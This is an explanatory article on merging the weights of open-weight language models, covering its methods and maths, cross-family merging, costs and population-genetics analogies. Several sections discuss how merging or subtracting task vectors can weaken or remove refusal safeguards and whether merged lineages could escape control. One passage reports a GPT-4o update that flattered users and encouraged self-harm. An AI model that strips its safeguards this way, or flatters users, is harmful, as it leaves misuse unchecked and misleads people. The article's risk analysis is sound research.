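# Model merging and the recombination of open-weight AI models

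## What model merging is and what the worry about it says

Model merging creates a new AI model by combining the learned numbers, called weights, inside two or more trained models. It usually needs little or no further training, so it costs far less than training the original models did, and both hobbyists and laboratories do it.

Those numbers are the model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next word or piece of a word. The weights are the fixed quantities in that arithmetic. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good, and from then on they determine what the model does. Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023 that many merges start from, has about seven billion weights. Muse Spark Open, a much larger model, has 816 billion, according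 to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A trained model is a set of files, and anybody who has the files can copy them, edit them or do arithmetic on the weights.

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send in questions and get back answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight is not quite the same as open source, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training software. That omission hardly matters for merging, which needs only the weights.

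Most people who download a model change it. The trained model they start from is the base model, and the most common way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as Japanese text or worked mathematics problems. A variant is any model made by changing a released one, whether by fine-tuning, merging or some other edit.

A merged model can outperform every model it was made from. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged three variants of Mistral-7B, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English. They tested the models on 250 mathematics problems written in Japanese, and counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The base model got 2 per cent. The Japanese variant, which was weak at mathematics, got 9.6 per cent, and the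 mathematics variants, which were weak at Japanese, got 18.4 and 30 per cent. The merge of all three got 52 per cent.

Nobody had trained that merged model to do mathematics in Japanese, though the team did use 1,069 other Japanese problems to choose among a thousand ways of mixing the three models. The choice mattered a good deal, since two standard methods at ordinary settings merged the same three into models that scored 4.4 and 35.2. The team could not take the obvious alternative of training one model on everything the three had learned from, because the developers of the two mathematics variants had never published their data.

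The models whose weights go into a merge are called its parents. The simplest method averages the parents' weights, position by position, and usually works only if the parents come from the same base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts merging with an ensemble, in which several models each answer a question and a program combines their answers. Running an ensemble of three models takes about three times as much computation as running one of them. A merged model takes only as much as a single parent, and users can share it as one file. Merging software is free, and the best-known toolkit, MergeKit, lets people use more elaborate methods that they could not have programmed themselves. Sakana AI (2024), the Tokyo company where Akiba and colleagues worked, noted in a later update that MergeKit had also adopted their search method.

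A merged model can itself be a parent. Akiba and colleagues merged their 52 per cent model again with one of its parents, the Japanese variant, this time by stacking layers from both, and the result scored 55.2. A set of models linked by descent is a lineage. Fine-tuning alone produces a lineage shaped like a tree, in which each model has one parent. Merging joins the branches, turning the tree into a network in which a model may descend from the same ancestor by several routes.

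### Which safeguards travel with a download

A company that runs a closed model can keep it from helping with harm in several ways, most of which are separate from the model's weights. It can filter the questions coming in and the answers going out, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. When a developer publishes filters alongside an open-weight model, users can trivially switch them off, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and nobody is in a position to check who the users are.

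The safeguards that remain when someone downloads a model are those that training has built into its weights. A safeguard, in this narrower sense, is a trained behaviour or a gap in knowledge meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The main trained behaviour is refusal. The developer fine-tunes the model until it declines requests for, say, instructions for making a weapon. Developers create gaps in knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by trying to remove the knowledge from the model afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

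Developers of open-weight models know that they can rely only on the safeguards trained into the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights were to be public. The model card, quoted in Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says the training was meant to make the model more resistant to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The card also recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore that recommendation.

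Neither sort of safeguard is permanent. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. Gaps in knowledge look somewhat sturdier, but the evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues describe work in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological hazards, and another attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, in which filtering was ineffective. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and does little to build lasting refusal or to keep out a narrow topic.

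The difference between a refusal and a gap in knowledge matters particularly for merging. A refusal is a learned behavior that a change to the weights may weaken, but a gap closes only when something supplies the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning can supply it if the person doing the fine-tuning has the dangerous text. A second parent model that never had the gap might also supply it, without the text, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

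### Why people compare merging with breeding

Some developers themselves use the language of breeding. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes a system in which models "compete, mate, and combine their strengths". A rule of "attraction" pairs each model with a partner that is strong where it is weak. In one trial, the system merged a model specialized in mathematics with one trained to act as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. The merged model did well at both mathematics and web shopping.

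Biologists call the mixing of genes from different parents recombination, and the word can also describe the mixing of models' traits. Suppose two useful mutations arise in two different bacteria. If the bacteria only divide and never exchange genes, no descendant can inherit both mutations. The two lines compete, and one useful mutation disappears with the line that loses. Sexual reproduction can put both into a single offspring, an advantage population geneticists call the Fisher–Muller effect. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, argues that merging does the same for models. A variant that someone only ever fine-tunes is like the dividing bacterium, since it doesn't gain what another team has trained into a different variant.

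The comparison with animals is limited because models can't mate on their own; a person or a program has to run the merge. In Gilestro's framework, every population of models therefore has an operator, which may be a laboratory, a company or an automated pipeline. The operator decides which models to merge and which offspring to keep, so the process is more like selective breeding than mating in the wild. The more alarming scenario, in which the offspring escape the breeder's control as hybrid honey bees once did in Brazil, would require something else to go wrong.

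### The three claims

People who worry about merging tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The first claim is that merged models gain abilities from several parents. This must happen at least sometimes, or people would not merge models, and in the Japanese example it is welcome. It becomes a concern when abilities that are harmless separately are dangerous in combination, or when the combination appears in a model that no developer tested because it did not exist when they tested its parents.

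The second claim is that merged models can lose their parents' safeguards. People who want a model that never refuses can already get one easily without merging, as the title of Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) indicates. The claim is therefore strongest when the loss is unintended. For example, someone might merge two well-behaved variants to improve their mathematics, test only the mathematics, and publish a model that also answers questions its parents refused.

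The third and strongest claim is that lineages of merged models, as they lengthen and cross, could become harder to control than any single released model. A single released model is already hard to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes every open-weight release as irreversible and says the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove than those of closed models. Supporting the third claim therefore requires showing that merging makes these problems worse, not just that merged models have them.

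### What "harder to control" means

"Control" can mean many things in arguments about AI, so it helps to split it into four questions that someone could in principle answer about a given model.

Refusal of harmful requests is the easiest property to measure. Researchers can give the parent models and the merged model the same list of harmful requests and compare their refusal rates, the share of requests each declines. A model can fail this test and still be under good control in every other respect, for instance if it never leaves one laboratory's computers.

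A model released directly by its developer usually comes with documentation of its origin, but a merged model's ancestry can be traced only if each person along the way kept and published a record. Without that ancestry, a person who learns of a flaw in one model cannot tell which others to check. A model produced by ten rounds of two-parent merging has 1,024 places in its family tree ten generations back, although the same few models would fill many of them, since compatible parents mostly share a base. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among its priorities, on the ground that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

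Once an open-weight model has been released, its developer cannot withdraw or correct every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so the company went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which the company could not have taken back. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, but the repair reaches only those users who choose to install it. Merging makes correction harder because repairing a parent model does not repair the merges people have already made from it. Somebody would have to repeat each merge with the new parent, and then every later merge that used the result.

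Whether people still decide which models to copy is the test that separates the third claim from ordinary complaints about untidy software. At present they mostly do, by choosing what to upload, download and run. When an automated pipeline merges models, scores them and keeps the best, the scoring rule determines part of that choice, although a person wrote the rule and can stop the program. A lineage would fail the test outright only if its models were copied and run without anyone choosing this, or despite efforts to stop it.

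Tse and colleagues deliberately left loss of control out of their list of risks that open-weight release makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it, and said they would add it if such evidence appeared. Their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has a stake in the answer. It also compares open release with closed release in general, and does not single out merging. Still, it puts the burden of proof on those who make the third claim.

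The kind of evidence varies widely from claim to claim. Evidence on the first claim comes from theory, partly borrowed from population genetics, and from controlled experiments and evolutionary searches in which researchers score a merged model against its parents on the same questions. Experiments can also settle much of the second claim by comparing refusal rates before and after a merge, while public repositories show whether the models people make and download resemble the ones in the experiments. Evidence on the third claim is more scattered. Repositories show how far lineages have grown and how well people document them, and legal and technical records bear on whether anyone can trace or withdraw a model. Experts disagree about whether people could lose control over the copying of models, and so far they argue mainly from analogy and from what models can do in other settings.

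## How the weights of several models are combined, and why it can work

A merging program handles a model as a long list of numbers in a fixed order. In two variants of Mistral-7B, the number in any given position is the weight of the connection between the same two units in the same layer. People can therefore add, subtract and average whole models position by position.

The formula for plain averaging is:

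merged = (A + B + …) / n

Here A, B and so on are the weights of the n parents. The parents can have unequal shares, such as 70 per cent and 30 per cent for two parents, as long as the shares add up to one.

Researchers averaged the weights of neural networks as early as the 1990s. The practice spread after Wortsman and colleagues published *Model Soups* in 2022. They fine-tuned image-recognition models many times and averaged the weights from those runs, instead of keeping only the best run as was usual. One of their methods, the greedy soup, starts with one model and adds another to the average only if doing so improves the score on held-out examples. Song and Zheng report that it consistently beat both the average of all the runs and the individual runs.

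The models in a soup had all learned the same job. Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), combined models that had learned different ones. They worked with the task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its base model, and so records only what fine-tuning changed. Task arithmetic adds the parents' task vectors together, scales the sum and puts it back on the base:

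merged = base + λ × (task vector of A + task vector of B + …)

The person doing the merge chooses λ, which scales the changes added to the base. When λ = 1/n, the formula reduces to plain averaging, so averaging two models is the same as adding half of each parent's changes to the base.

People can also subtract a task vector. If someone fine-tunes a copy of a model on toxic text and subtracts that task vector from the original, the resulting model tends to write less toxic text. The arithmetic is the same whatever the task vector contains, so someone could also subtract one that carries a safeguard.

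### What happens to a change that only one parent holds

A real task vector has billions of entries, but four are enough to show the main difficulty. Suppose fine-tuning changed four weights of the base model by (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.6) in parent A and by (−0.1, 0.7, 0.4, −0.3) in parent B. The average of these changes is (0.35, 0.3, 0.45, 0.15).

The third weight rose by similar amounts in both parents, so the average keeps that change almost intact. The first weight changed a lot only in A, and the average is 0.35, less than half of A's 0.8. The fourth weight changed in opposite directions in the two parents, which leaves a quarter of A's change. Averaging more parents dilutes changes further. With ten parents, a change found in only one of them shrinks to a tenth of its size.

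Averaging affects skills and safeguards in the same way. If the first weight matters for A's mathematics, the merged model has less than half of the adjustment that made A good at mathematics. If it matters for a refusal that A's developer trained in and B lacks, the same fraction of that adjustment is lost. Averaging leaves a safeguard that the shared base already had unchanged, because it is not in the task vectors, unless one parent's fine-tuning undid it. In that case, averaging two parents reverses half of the change that undid it. We can't predict from this arithmetic how the merged model will behave, since half of a change in the weights need not produce half of a skill or make the model refuse half as often.

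Raising λ to 1 makes task arithmetic add the task vectors at full size, which gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3). This nearly restores the changes that only one parent held, but the third weight, where the parents agreed, now moves about twice as far as either parent moved it.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, starts from a different complaint about averaging, which is that it shortens vectors. In the example A has length 1.12 and B has length 0.87, but their average has length only 0.66, because the two point in different directions and partly cancel. SLERP moves from one parent to the other along an arc, where averaging cuts straight across:

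merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × B

Ω is the angle between the parents, and t runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). The formula comes from a 1985 paper by Ken Shoemake on animating rotations in computer graphics. Halfway along the arc, it gives (0.53, 0.46, 0.68, 0.23), which has length 1.00. But people usually apply SLERP to the parents' full weights rather than their task vectors. Two variants of one base have nearly the same full weights, so the angle between them is tiny, and as Ω approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain average.

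In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) trace the dilution to two causes: small, unimportant changes in one parent weaken important ones in another, and parents change the same weight in opposite directions. Their method, TIES, addresses these causes in three steps.

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Dropping the smallest entry of each leaves A = (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.6) and B = (0, 0.7, 0.4, −0.3).
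2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. All four totals here are positive, including the fourth, where 0.6 outweighs −0.3.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign. The result is (0.8, 0.7, 0.45, 0.6).

The program then multiplies the result by λ, here 1, and adds it to the base.

| Change to the base | 1st weight | 2nd weight | 3rd weight | 4th weight |
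|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Parent B | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| SLERP of the task vectors, halfway | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

TIES restores the changes made by only one model to their full size and does not inflate the change the models share. Yadav and colleagues trim much more than the example does, keeping only the largest 20 per cent of changes. They had found, across models for eleven tasks, that a model trimmed this way performed about as well as before.

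TIES favours large changes, though, and the changes that produce a safeguard may be small. If the fourth entries had been 0.3 and −0.6, the vote would have gone to B and the merged model would have lost A's change. The trimming step could remove a refusal spread over many small changes. TIES also processes each weight separately, so it may miss conflicting conventions, where two parents answer the same kind of question in incompatible ways.

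### Dropping at random, weighing by importance, stacking layers

DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also thins out the task vectors before merging, but at random. It deletes each entry with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, it deletes about nine entries in ten and multiplies the rest by ten, so the expected change to each weight stays the same. Two vectors thinned this much overlap at only about one position in a hundred. The method depends on having a great many entries. With p = 0.5, parent A in the example might become (1.6, 0, 1.0, 0), a poor copy of A, but over millions of weights the deletions and enlargements can largely offset each other. Task arithmetic or TIES can then combine the thinned vectors.

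Fisher-weighted averaging, from Matena and Raffel (2022), gives more say to the parent for which a particular weight matters more. If the weight has value a in one parent and b in the other, with importances f and g, then

merged weight = (f × a + g × b) / (f + g)

The importance is the weight's Fisher information. Estimating it involves running the parent on examples of its task, measuring how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a tiny change in that weight, and averaging the squares of those responses. Suppose the first weight in the example is nine times as important to A as to B. The merged change is then (9 × 0.8 − 0.1) / 10 = 0.71, compared with 0.35 for the plain average. But the calculation needs examples from each parent's task, which people who download a finished model often don't have.

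Yadav and colleagues compared most of these methods on T5-large, a language model from Google, tuning any adjustable settings on held-out data. Separate models, each fine-tuned for its own task, scored 88.8 on average. Plain averaging of their weights reduced that to 59.6, while Fisher weighting scored 64.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9. TIES, the best of these merging methods, recovered more than half of what plain averaging lost, and task arithmetic recovered a little less than half. The ranking changed on the smaller T5-base without tuning, where task arithmetic scored 73.2 and TIES 69.7.

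Dilution may hardly matter with only two parents. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged the chat version of Llama-2-7B with Meditron-7B, a variant of the same base trained further on a large body of medical text. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the parents scored 35.9 and 38.4. The plain average scored 39.1, SLERP 39.2, TIES 38.7, and the combination of DARE and TIES 36.4. On a general-knowledge test, the average beat both parents, and TIES scored slightly below the better parent. Averaging and SLERP scored almost the same on every test, as expected if the angle between the parents was small.

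The remaining method, stacking, builds a new model by copying some layers from one parent and some from another, without doing arithmetic on the weights. The new model often has more layers than either parent. Hobbyists call the results "frankenmerges". Goddard and colleagues cite the best known, Goliath-120b, as a popular example, and note that the developers of SOLAR-10.7B used stacking as the first step in enlarging a model. Stacking works as well as it does partly because each layer adds a correction to a running set of numbers and passes the sum along, so a layer from a sibling model receives roughly the sort of input it had in training. Stacking doesn't dilute either parent's weights, but a larger model needs more computing power to run.

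### Why averaging does not destroy the models

Averaging the weights of two good models does not necessarily produce a good model. Small changes can compound across a neural network's many steps, and most settings of its weights produce gibberish.

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every location is a possible setting of all the weights, so that trained models sit in valleys. Mixing two parents in varying proportions traces the straight line between them:

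mixture(t) = (1 − t) × A + t × B, with t going from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises more than a small tolerance above the loss of the worse model. The height of any rise between them is called the loss barrier. Frankle and colleagues formulated the idea this way in 2020 and showed that networks that share the early part of their training are often connected. Variants of one base model share nearly all of their training. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and the variants stay in the same region of low loss as the base model.

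Song and Zheng give an inequality that shows why distance matters:

loss of the average ≤ mean loss of the parents + (K / 8) × d²

Here, d is the distance between the parents and K is a limit on how sharply the landscape curves. Halving the distance cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. For two models trained from separate starting points, d is so large that the inequality gives no useful limit on the damage.

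The inequality limits the harm but does not explain how a merged model can beat both parents. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), offers one explanation by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. If each parent took one step from the base on its own data, its task vector would be that step, and the sum of the task vectors would be the step produced by training on both datasets together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the approximation gets worse as the parents drift further from the base.

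The connection can fail even between variants of the same base model. Song and Zheng note that variants trained with very different learning rates, or step sizes, can end up in separate valleys, and that averages get worse as people add more models trained on unrelated tasks. They also list as an open question why the shared valley in large language models is wide enough to hold so many variants. Researchers only partly understand why merging variants of one base model works, so people still have to test each merge.

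### Networks that were trained separately

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same thing can produce a useless network. For example, a tiny network might have one input and two hidden units, which perform the intermediate calculations. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the two. With weights 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of its input, turning both 5 and −5 into 5. A second network with the weights in the opposite order, −1 and 1, does the same. Averaging the two networks makes both weights zero, so the output is zero for every input.

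Swapping the second network's units before averaging solves the problem, and it does not change what that network computes as long as each unit keeps its connections. But a layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), a network with L such layers has (n!)ᴸ, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid the problem because they keep its order.

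Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022, with a method called Git Re-Basin, that putting the hidden units of small networks into matching order could remove much of the barrier between them. Large language models are harder to match because nearly all of them are transformers, which can differ in more ways and still do the same thing. One can also reorder a transformer's larger components, and even rotate the coordinate system its layers use to pass numbers to one another, without changing what the model does. Two separately trained transformers may differ in all these ways at once. Matching methods that learn from data, such as one by Theus and colleagues in 2025, had mostly worked on models with at most tens of millions of weights.

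Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to models with about seven billion weights. They used pairs of openly released models that had identical designs but were trained separately. One pair consisted of two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each Pythia model scored about 13 on Wikipedia text, but a direct average of their weights scored 558. Li and Shen then adjusted the coordinates of both models to make mixtures of the two predict well, without changing what either model computes. This lowered the average's perplexity to 15.7. For a pair of 7-billion-weight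 OLMo models with perplexities of about 11, the same method lowered the average's perplexity from around 30,000 to 52, which is much better but still poor.

Matching models by comparing only their weights, as Git Re-Basin does, hardly helped on models of this kind; for the Pythia pair with a billion weights, it made the barrier slightly worse. Li and Shen had to train the alignment on text, which took about a day on four graphics processors for the largest models. The training text came from the same collection as the test text, so the perplexities probably make the result look better than it is. Scores on other tasks also suggest that re-alignment restores fluent prediction much more fully than it restores the parent models' other abilities. On a set of science questions, the billion-weight Pythia model scored 83.9, the raw average 35.5 and the aligned average 64.4. On a test of physical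 common sense with two options per question, the scores were 71.0, 54.4 and 56.4, so the aligned average did little better than guessing.

### Parents with different architectures

Li and Shen's method still needs parent models of the same shape. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models differ in the number and width of their layers, so many weights in one model have no counterpart in another to average with. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, add that even where two families have parts with the same function, the weights in those parts are in unrelated coordinates. Several teams nevertheless found partial ways to merge models from different families in 2026.

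The most direct attempt merges models of different sizes from the same family. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) enlarged a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to match the shape of the 32-billion one, setting the added weights so that its answers barely changed, and then mixed the two. The parents averaged 70.4 and 74.2 over sixteen benchmarks, and the best mixture reached 75.3. They also cut a 32-billion model down to the size of a 3-billion one and mixed a small proportion of it into the smaller model, whose score rose from 54.6 to 57.2.

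These gains came only when the merged model was almost entirely one parent. The successful merges used between 1 and 5 per cent of the other parent, and performance collapsed anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Any change that small might have helped as much, so Fan and colleagues tried adding random noise of the same size to the 3-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, the original model scored 65.7, the noisy one 68.1 and the merged one 70.3, so noise alone accounts for about half of the gain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 64.3, 65.7 and 72.6, so noise accounts for much less of it.

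Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, match units that behave alike. They feed the same text to a large model and a small one, record how strongly every unit responds, and use optimal transport to find which combination of the large model's units best matches each unit in the small one. They then use these matches to transfer weights, but only into the small model's most active units, and again in small amounts, with about 5 to 15 per cent working best. A Malaysian model with a billion weights rose from 42.3 to 46.2 on humanities questions after receiving weights from a Llama model with 8 billion, and to 48.8 after some further training. Gains were smaller elsewhere. The Indonesian average rose from 38.4 to 39.2, and the transfer did not help on medical questions until further training followed. The size of the donor made little difference. With a donor of only a billion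 weights, the Malaysian model still reached 47.7 after further training, so most of the improvement cannot have come from knowledge that only the larger models had.

Chen and colleagues combine adapters, the small sets of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods add while leaving the base model unchanged. They train a separate network that takes a Qwen adapter and outputs a correction to a Llama adapter. Across six tests of extracting facts from text, a Llama model corrected in this way averaged 71.4, compared with 67.6 for merging adapters that had all been trained on Llama and 78.4 for fine-tuning Llama directly on each task. The method does transfer between model families, but it requires training the extra network, which takes data and loses much of the computation that merging saves.

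None of these teams combined two architectures equally while keeping the abilities of both. For now, models descended from the same base model can be merged easily, but merging across families takes specialist work and transfers comparatively little.

### What a merge costs

Merging models within a family takes very little computation. Averaging two models takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 14 billion operations for a pair of 7-billion-weight models. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so fine-tuning on a single token takes more operations than the merge. Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens, a modest dataset, would take about thirty million times as many.

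Merging also needs less equipment than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with 7 billion weights in the standard way takes more than 100 gigabytes of fast memory, because the computer must hold several numbers for every weight at once. Adapters reduce this a great deal, but the computer still has to run the model on every example. Merging doesn't require running the model. MergeKit loads only the pieces it needs for each operation, and Goddard and colleagues say it works on a personal laptop with no graphics processor. Eight gigabytes of graphics memory is enough to speed it up, according to Arcee's *mergekit* page.

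Users list the parent models, the merge method and the settings in a short text file, which others can copy and change. The program then produces the merged model and a draft description that users can publish with it. One command can run several merges in sequence, using earlier results as parents for later ones, so a single file can describe several generations of models.

These figures leave out training the parent models, which someone else has usually done, and searching for good settings. To compare settings, someone has to test every candidate, which means running the model thousands of times. *MERGE3*, a 2025 paper on reducing the computation needed for automatic searches, estimates that a thousand-trial search like that of Akiba and colleagues would take more than a month on one high-end consumer graphics card. Testing a merged model therefore takes far more computation than making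 it, and people can upload one without testing it.

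## Population genetics applied to generations of models

People can merge a merged model again, so the effects may build up over generations. Population genetics, whose founding works appeared in about 1930, provides mathematics for inheritance over many generations. In September 2026, Gilestro, of the life sciences department at Imperial College London, applied it to AI models. He treats retraining from a single parent as asexual reproduction and merging as sexual reproduction, and tests the comparison in an exact simulation, in small neural networks and in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Two Claude models helped him design the experiments and, under his direction, wrote the code and the first draft of the paper.

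### How a line of models loses what it knows

In the simulation, a model's knowledge is a list of items, which stand for facts or skills. Each item has a frequency, the chance that one sample of the model's output contains it. To make a child, the program draws n samples from the parent and gives every item the frequency it has among those samples. A rare item that happens not to turn up disappears. Biologists call this kind of loss by chance genetic drift, and the procedure is mathematically identical to the Wright–Fisher process, their standard model of it. If H is the chance that two samples contain different items, then on average

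H after t generations = H at the start × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 200 samples per generation, half the variety is gone after about 138 generations.

Fresh real data can halt the decline. Suppose each generation also learns from m real examples, with m much smaller than n. Then

H in the long run ≈ H of the real data × 2m / (2m + 1)

The number of inherited samples does not affect how much variety is kept. Ten real examples per generation keep 95 per cent of it, whether they are added to 200 inherited samples or two million. Keeping one particular rare item takes far more real examples. If one real example in 10,000 contains the item, a batch of 10,000 real examples has only a 63 per cent chance of including it.

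Trained networks followed these formulas only roughly. In one test, each generation of an image generator trained on images of handwritten digits produced by the previous generation. The first network produced thirty kinds of digit, but only one kind remained within fifteen generations. Adding about 10 per cent real digits to the training data in each generation preserved all thirty.

A lineage can also recover a lost item from another lineage that still has it. If each of N parents independently holds the item with probability q, the chance that at least one holds it is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For three parents and q = 0.3, that is 66 per cent. The chance is lower if the parents are similar, and with a correlation of 0.5 between them it drops to 48 per cent. Whether the child receives the item depends on how the operator combines the parents.

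### Averaging as blending inheritance

Plain averaging resembles a theory of heredity that biologists gave up more than a century ago. Under blending inheritance, a child's trait is the mean of its parents' traits:

child = (parent 1 + parent 2) / 2

If parents pair at random, each child is the average of its parents, and the trait has variance V among the parents, then the variance among the children is (V + V) / 4, or V / 2. After ten generations, about a thousandth of the variance remains. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, concludes that blending quickly makes a population uniform, which leaves natural selection little variation to act on. A rare advantage also halves each generation. An animal that is 8 units better than all the others has children who are 4 units better and grandchildren who are 2 units better. Textbooks usually credit the engineer Fleeming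 Jenkin, who reviewed *On the Origin of Species* in 1867, with this objection to Darwin's theory.

Mendel removed the difficulty by discovering that organisms pass on traits in units that are inherited whole or not at all. The objection was also overstated, because new mutations keep replacing some of the variation lost to blending. *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance* (2015) calculates that a population of N individuals would still adapt under blending, but 2N times more slowly than under Mendelian inheritance.

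Gilestro proves a related result for models trained on other models' output. For example, each parent might have a 10 per cent chance of having learned a fact, which appears in one in 10,000 outputs of a parent that has learned it. A child is trained on 1,000 outputs. If they all come from one parent chosen at random, the fact reaches the child about 1 per cent of the time. If they come from an equal blend of ten parents, the fact is much more likely to be somewhere in the blend but correspondingly rarer there. The chance is still about 1 per cent, so having more parents doesn't help. Averaging does help with common items, because the child depends less on which parent it happened to get.

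The proof concerns averages of models' outputs, whereas merging averages their weights, so it applies to merging only by analogy. The analogy is close because averaging weights also dilutes whatever only one parent holds. The simulation avoids this dilution if the child receives each item at the highest frequency found in any parent, but someone must check which parent that is. The nearest practical equivalent for language models is routing, which keeps the parents intact and sends each question to the one trained for it.

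### Uniting abilities from separate lines

The Fisher–Muller effect is the advantage of bringing two useful mutations together in one descendant through recombination, and it comes largely from a shorter wait. Suppose mutations A and B each occur once in a million births, in a population of a million. Each then appears about once per generation, but almost always in different individuals. Without recombination, a descendant can have both only if B arises again among the carriers of A, which happens about once in 1,000 generations while there are 1,000 carriers. With recombination, a carrier of A and a carrier of B can produce a child with both straight away.

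The advantage of recombination depends on the size of the population. According to *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009), the biologist John Maynard Smith showed that recombination makes no difference in an infinite population, and later work found that the advantage exists only in large but finite ones. Cooper tested for the advantage in the bacterium *E. coli* in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*. After 1,000 generations, the lines that could recombine had improved more than those that could not, according to *Bacterial Solutions to the Problem of Sex*. He also followed one useful mutation that arose in both kinds of line, and found that competing mutations slowed its spread only in the lines without recombination.

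Gilestro looked for the same effect by merging three specialists that shared a base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each had its own adapter, trained on list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. A program marked the answers. With the base of 0.5 billion weights, merged models answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best parent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. At 7 billion weights, the scores were 87% and 81%, averaged over three seeds. The merged models were also the only ones that could do all three kinds of task. With SmolLM2, a different base with 1.7 billion weights, merged models scored 66% and the best parent 61%.

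These gains are modest and come from few runs. At the smallest size, the plain average beat the best parent in four of the five seeds, which could be chance (p = 0.09). TIES, the merging method that discards conflicting changes, beat the best parent more clearly, but Gilestro could not distinguish its results from those of the plain average.

Averaging lost its advantage on harder puzzles. At 7 billion weights, the plain average and the best parent both scored 0.41, while routing scored 0.50 and led in every seed. On SmolLM2, routing scored 0.33 and averaging 0.17, which was below the best parent. Gilestro attributes the difference to headroom, the gap between the average's score and the score the specialists would get if every question went to the right one. On the easy puzzles, the 7-billion-weight average already got everything right in two of the three families, so dilution did little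 harm. These tests favored routing because the program was given the right specialist for each question, which a public user would need some way to work out.

An operator can also make many merges with different proportions and keep the best. On the hard tasks, this outperformed using preset proportions in every seed, including one in which the preset blend failed badly.

### Six generations of merging

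To study what happens when merged models learn something new and then merge again, Gilestro ran three lineages for six generations, all starting from a Qwen2.5 base with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. A child continued training its parent's adapter on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of the old ones, which it needed to avoid forgetting them. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so a lineage's early merge partners had skills it lacked, but by the end all three had learned the same skills.

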